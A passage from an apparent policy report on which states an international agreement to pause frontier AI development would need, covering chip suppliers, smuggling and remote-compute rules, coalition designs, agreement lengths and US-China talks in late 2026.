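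| Russia | At least a year behind the frontier | United States, which has done most of what it can, and China | Very unlikely |
| Canada | Behind Mistral's | United States, by withholding chips | Very unlikely |
| Israel | No published model near the frontier | United States, by withholding chips | Very unlikely |
| Switzerland and Singapore | Far behind the frontier | United States, by withholding chips | Very unlikely |

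These verdicts assume that the leaders keep improving, so they understate a state's chances under an agreement that holds the frontier still.

### A test for membership

A state must join if it meets either of these conditions:

- It could reach the frontier while the agreement lasts, and members could not stop it by withholding chips.
- Members need its territory or its factories to enforce the terms.

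Other states would be useful members, but the agreement could work without them. Canada, for example, would need many more American chips to build a frontier model and makes nothing that chipmakers couldn't buy elsewhere, so a short agreement could start without it. The first condition excludes fewer states over time, because nobody can withhold chips that a state already has.

| Role | Main states | What an agreement needs from them |
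|---|---|---|
| Developers | United States, China | Limits on their own laboratories |
| Latent developers | France, United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, UAE, Russia, perhaps Canada, India and Israel | A promise not to catch up during a pause |
| Suppliers | Taiwan, Netherlands, South Korea, Japan | Records of what they sell, and no sales to states that refuse inspection |
| Compute hosts | UAE, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia, Indonesia, India | Access for inspectors |

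Some states have several roles. South Korea trains models, makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory and plans to host gigawatts of data centers. The United States is also the most important supplier, because its companies design most AI chips.

Malaysia has no prospect of building a frontier model, but an agreement would need it almost from the start because it hosts data centers that probably serve Chinese companies, and neither the United States nor China can send inspectors there without its consent. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, used Epoch AI's data to locate such data centers outside China and found that about 94% of their computing power is at three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Those sites and one on the Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026.

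Malaysia has begun to collect the information that inspectors would want. Its trade minister said in November that data centers would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

### Taiwan's factories and ASML's machines

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the processors for nearly all the leading AI chips, and most of them go through packaging plants in Taiwan. An inspector there could count new chips before they ship, which is much easier than searching for them later in data centers around the world.

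Taiwan can't simply sign a treaty. The UN General Assembly gave China's seat to the government in Beijing in 1971, only about a dozen states recognize Taiwan, and China would reject any text that listed it as a state.

Nuclear inspectors have worked around Taiwan's disputed status for more than fifty years. Taiwan ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970, while it still held China's UN seat. In 1971 it signed an inspection agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the agency has kept inspecting its reactors without treating it as a state. The arrangement isn't foolproof. When Washington forced Taiwan to end a secret weapons program in 1988, the decisive evidence came from a defecting scientist rather than the inspectors.

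An AI agency could make a similar three-way agreement with Washington and the authorities in Taipei. China might insist that its own signature covered Taiwan, but Taipei would refuse, because accepting this would give Beijing a claim to oversee TSMC. A clause stating that inspections do not affect Taiwan's legal status might satisfy both sides.

ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, matters more to a long agreement than to a short one. Factories that already have the machines could keep producing chips, so a ban on new sales would change little in the first year. Over ten years, Dutch export licences would largely determine who could open a new factory. ASML sells only a few dozen of these machines a year, and each is as big as a bus, so they are easy to track. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell them to China. As a founding member, China would probably demand an end to that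 ban, or equal limits on everyone's new factories.

### Whether the United States and China are enough

An agreement between only the United States and China would be much easier to negotiate than a larger one. The case for it depends on four premises: only these two states have frontier developers, other states have too few chips to catch up, the two can control who gets new chips, and they would keep doing so.

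The leading AI developers are all in the United States and China today, but an agreement between just those two states would guarantee only a short pause. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they expect the next state to catch up in a couple of years. Mistral might need less time, since it is nine or ten months behind.

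In January 2026, the AI chips outside the United States and China were equivalent to about 2.7 million H100s. American companies own many of them, and Washington could give those companies orders. It could not give orders to Mistral, Sber in Russia, the South Korean government, or the owners of the public supercomputers in Germany, Switzerland and Britain. Those six owners have about 140,000 H100-equivalents in total. If one of them had all of those chips, it could repeat the Grok 4 training run in about three and a half months.

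New chips could also come from China. Epoch AI finds that the software for Chinese AI chips is buggy and poorly documented. As a result, developers prefer Western chips, but they can train on Chinese ones at extra cost. To discourage buyers, the US government warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" American export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. That month a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project with thousands of Ascend chips, and her office withdrew the statement a day later.

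Chinese chip exports are small for now because Huawei can't meet demand at home. If a pause stopped the largest training runs at Chinese laboratories, Huawei would have chips to spare and a reason to sell them abroad. A two-state agreement would therefore have to limit China's chip exports as well as its laboratories.

#### Smuggling

Chips also go missing on the way to legal buyers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two estimates of smuggling into China. The first takes the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors and journalists say left legal channels and adds an allowance for undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of resellers in China by how much each sells. Epoch assumes that investigators have detected about a quarter of the smuggling, but the share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%, which is the main reason its final range is wide.

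The largest suspected leak in Malaysia involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved in court that the other roughly 50,000 went to China.

Even Epoch's lowest estimate of total chip smuggling, 290,000 H100-equivalents, is almost ten times what Mistral has near Paris. A smaller state would find it harder to smuggle on this scale without China's dozens of resellers and legal trade in banned chips. If China joined an agreement and outlawed that trade, the biggest market for smuggled chips would close. Malaysia and Singapore would still have to check shipments, since smugglers could use the same routes for other customers.

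#### The rule on rented computing power

A developer can rent chips abroad instead of importing them. In March 2025, Chinese engineers carried hard drives full of training data to Malaysia, built models on Nvidia chips there and planned to take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation cited by Fortune (2025). ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad now provide a fifth of China's computing power and a third of what is suitable for frontier training, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

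In November 2026, the US Commerce Department tried to close this route. Its new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data center abroad that gives companies from China, Russia, Iran and 19 other countries more than a small amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts the limit at about 758 H100s, added up across linked sites. The seller must also find out who the data center's customers are, and assume the worst if the data center won't answer.

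A US rule gives data centers that already exceed its limit 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though American companies can report their shipments instead.

The rule supports the premise that Washington can control chips in other countries. Within days, TSMC and Samsung began pausing shipments to some Chinese customers, according to a Financial Times report that ChinaTalk cites. Neither Taiwan nor South Korea had to sign anything. The rule would also cover a Kazakh company that wanted to rent a large cluster to Sber.

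However, a restraint agreement would need a much lower limit. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and let people keep 16 H100s outside monitored sites. At 40% of peak speed, 758 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 38 days, while 16 would take five years. The rule also doesn't cover data centers inside the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia.

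The weakest premise is that both states would keep enforcing the limits. ChinaTalk estimates that each tenth of the rented computing power that the rule stops will set back China's supply for frontier training by a little over a month by the end of 2028. Stopping half of it would therefore delay that supply by about half a year, but the Commerce Department may not enforce the rule. The rule exempts systems that recommend videos or products, and a company that ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, provides 69% of the revenue of the largest operator in Johor.

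A week after the rule came out, President Trump pressed Nvidia's board to bring back Jensen Huang. If an agreement relied on American licences alone, it would depend on each president's interest in it, and China could not independently check that the licences were working. The United States and China could start a pause by themselves, but they would soon need help from Malaysia and Taiwan to verify it.

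### Three designs for a wider agreement

#### A coalition led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to found a coalition and recruit other states. Members would gain security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and states that refused to join could face economic sanctions.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the plan to the alliance between Britain and the Soviet Union, which set aside their hostility to fight Germany in the Second World War. It argues that threats of punishment wouldn't be enough, because some governments and companies want to win the AI race too badly, so members would have to make it impossible for anyone to build superintelligence by unsafe methods. They might accept the cost if they saw the danger clearly, since the United States spent over 40% of its yearly output on the Second World War at the war's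 peak.

The main problem is that neither the American nor the Chinese government treats AI as a common enemy. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Britain and the Soviet Union united after Germany attacked both, whereas American companies sell AI and American investors profit from it.

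MIRI replies that the danger will become clearer, and that the plan needs only one of the two governments to be fairly convinced and the other to have serious doubts. This political prediction could easily be wrong. Still, Scher and colleagues have written a draft agreement and a series of smaller steps toward it, which would save time if a serious accident changed minds.

#### A middle-power coalition

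In another design, middle powers would sign an agreement without waiting for the superpowers. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and limit imports of AI services from them. If any state did dangerous AI research outside the agreed checks, all members would impose the same penalties, fixed in advance. These would start with tighter export controls and could escalate to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as an imminent armed attack and claim a right to self-defense.

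The agreement would take effect once its signatories had 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and South Korea together have over a quarter of the world's output but only about 9% of its people, so they would miss the population target. The EU and India would narrowly meet both targets by themselves, so India could decide whether the agreement takes effect.

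Members would depend on American chips, and often on American troops, while trying to pressure the United States. Washington could retaliate against the most exposed members or buy them off one by one. A superpower that thought it was close to superintelligence might also accept total isolation temporarily in exchange for a permanent lead.

Supporters of the design answer that the threshold protects early signatories, because nobody has to impose penalties until the group is large. They also expect the coalition to change the rivalry between the superpowers. If China joined, for example, it could help isolate the United States. The plan would have to succeed before either superpower believed it was about to win, but middle powers have so far moved slowly.

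A milder version would use market access. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarizes a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that middle powers admit to their markets only AI products that have passed pre-release safety tests and independent audits. Companies might comply to keep their customers, but they could meet those conditions and still train larger models every year.

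#### Chips in return for inspection

Belfield proposes that an international agency certify each state's regulation of its AI developers, and that only certified states be allowed to import the best chips, which would give states a reason to join. He argues that this could be easier to enforce than the nuclear equivalent. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control, while many of the steps in making AI chips can each be done by only one to three companies.

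The nearest precedent is the Biden administration's January 2025 rule, which let 18 allies buy advanced chips without licences and capped sales to many other countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Washington ranked states mainly by how much it trusted them, not by how well they regulated AI developers. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

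The bargain would be weakest during a pause, because a state that wants to reach a fixed level may already have enough chips, while one trying to win a race needs new ones every year. Belfield himself says the idea would be much less attractive if developers found far more efficient methods.

States would still want new chips for hospitals, banks and offices, and would need to replace old ones as they wear out, so the offer would keep some value. A bigger obstacle is that the United States would have to stop using chip licences for other purposes. In 2026 it eased the UAE's access to chips in return for help against Iran, which was unrelated to AI safety.

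Belfield's bargain could work inside either of the other designs. It also has the best starting point, because the American licensing system already exists. However, Washington now uses that system against China rather than in cooperation with it.

### Agreements of one, five and ten years

Suppose the leaders stop at a training run ten times as large as Grok 4's, and research elsewhere cuts the compute needed for the same result threefold every year. The table shows how long different chip owners would need to repeat the run when the agreement ended, with their chips running at 40% of peak speed.

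| Length of agreement | Mistral's site near Paris | All of Russia's chips, by a central guess | 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.4 years | 6.6 years | over 8,000 years |
| 5 years | 20 days | 30 days | about 100 years |
| 10 years | 2 hours | 3 hours | 5 months |

A one-year agreement could work with only the United States and China as parties, if Malaysia and the UAE also admitted inspectors to the data centers that American and Chinese developers use. American licences could cover the suppliers for that year. France is a borderline case because Mistral has improved faster than assumed in the table. A French promise not to train models larger than the leaders' would be an easy precaution.

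A five-year agreement would need around twenty members. France, Germany, Britain, Japan, South Korea, the UAE and India should all have enough chips by then, and nobody could take them back. Taiwan and the Netherlands would also have to take part, because China is unlikely to trust American licences for five years. Russia would have enough chips too. Many of its smuggled servers might break down, but 5,000 working H100-equivalents could repeat the training run in about four months.

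After ten years, a few racks of chips might be enough, and almost every state could afford them. The agreement would need nearly universal membership, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty with its roughly 190 parties, and inspectors would have to look for very small clusters. By then the run would take about 8.5 × 10²² FLOP, so the limits that Scher and colleagues propose would still require approval for it but would no longer ban it.

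The ten-year figures assume that efficiency keeps improving at the same rate throughout, which is doubtful. If it stopped improving, Mistral's site would need 13 years to repeat the run, and a ten-year agreement could work with far fewer members. This difference is the best argument for limiting research as well as training, though research is much harder to police. Without such limits, members would have to add states and lower the thresholds every few years.

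### Official talks in December 2026

American and Chinese officials are discussing the risks of AI but not a limit on its development. At their September summit, Trump and Xi agreed to begin a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses the Trump administration's term for AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

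On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described its aims as sharing ways to test models before release, keeping people in control and alerting each other to serious incidents. He didn't say whether the alert channel was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese account mentioned human control of AI in general but no military limits. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had already agreed that people should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Neither government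 has explained how it would check that the new promise is kept, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Chips are the main source of friction. China's commerce ministry said the November rule broke the understandings between the two leaders, and it threatened countermeasures. But on 24 November it extended its pause on export curbs for gallium and other minerals that American industry needs, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

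In the United States, six companies have signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety. They agreed on 3 December to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An international agreement could build on these audits, but the companies can still train models of any size.

Middle powers have done more to call for controls. According to Chatham House, the UAE and Singapore signed the autumn statement by 20 countries and the EU, which Norway and Finland led, but Britain did not. On 9 November France launched a declaration on AI safety that Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Bahrain and Canada have joined, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* describes the declaration as a non-binding promise to share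 information about risks and warn of serious incidents.

Japan and the Netherlands are useful signatories because they supply the chip industry, but the declaration doesn't commit them to withholding anything. The French government's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to overseeing models. The next large AI meeting is a summit in Geneva in June 2027, where LaForge and Orr want middle powers to propose international red lines for frontier AI.
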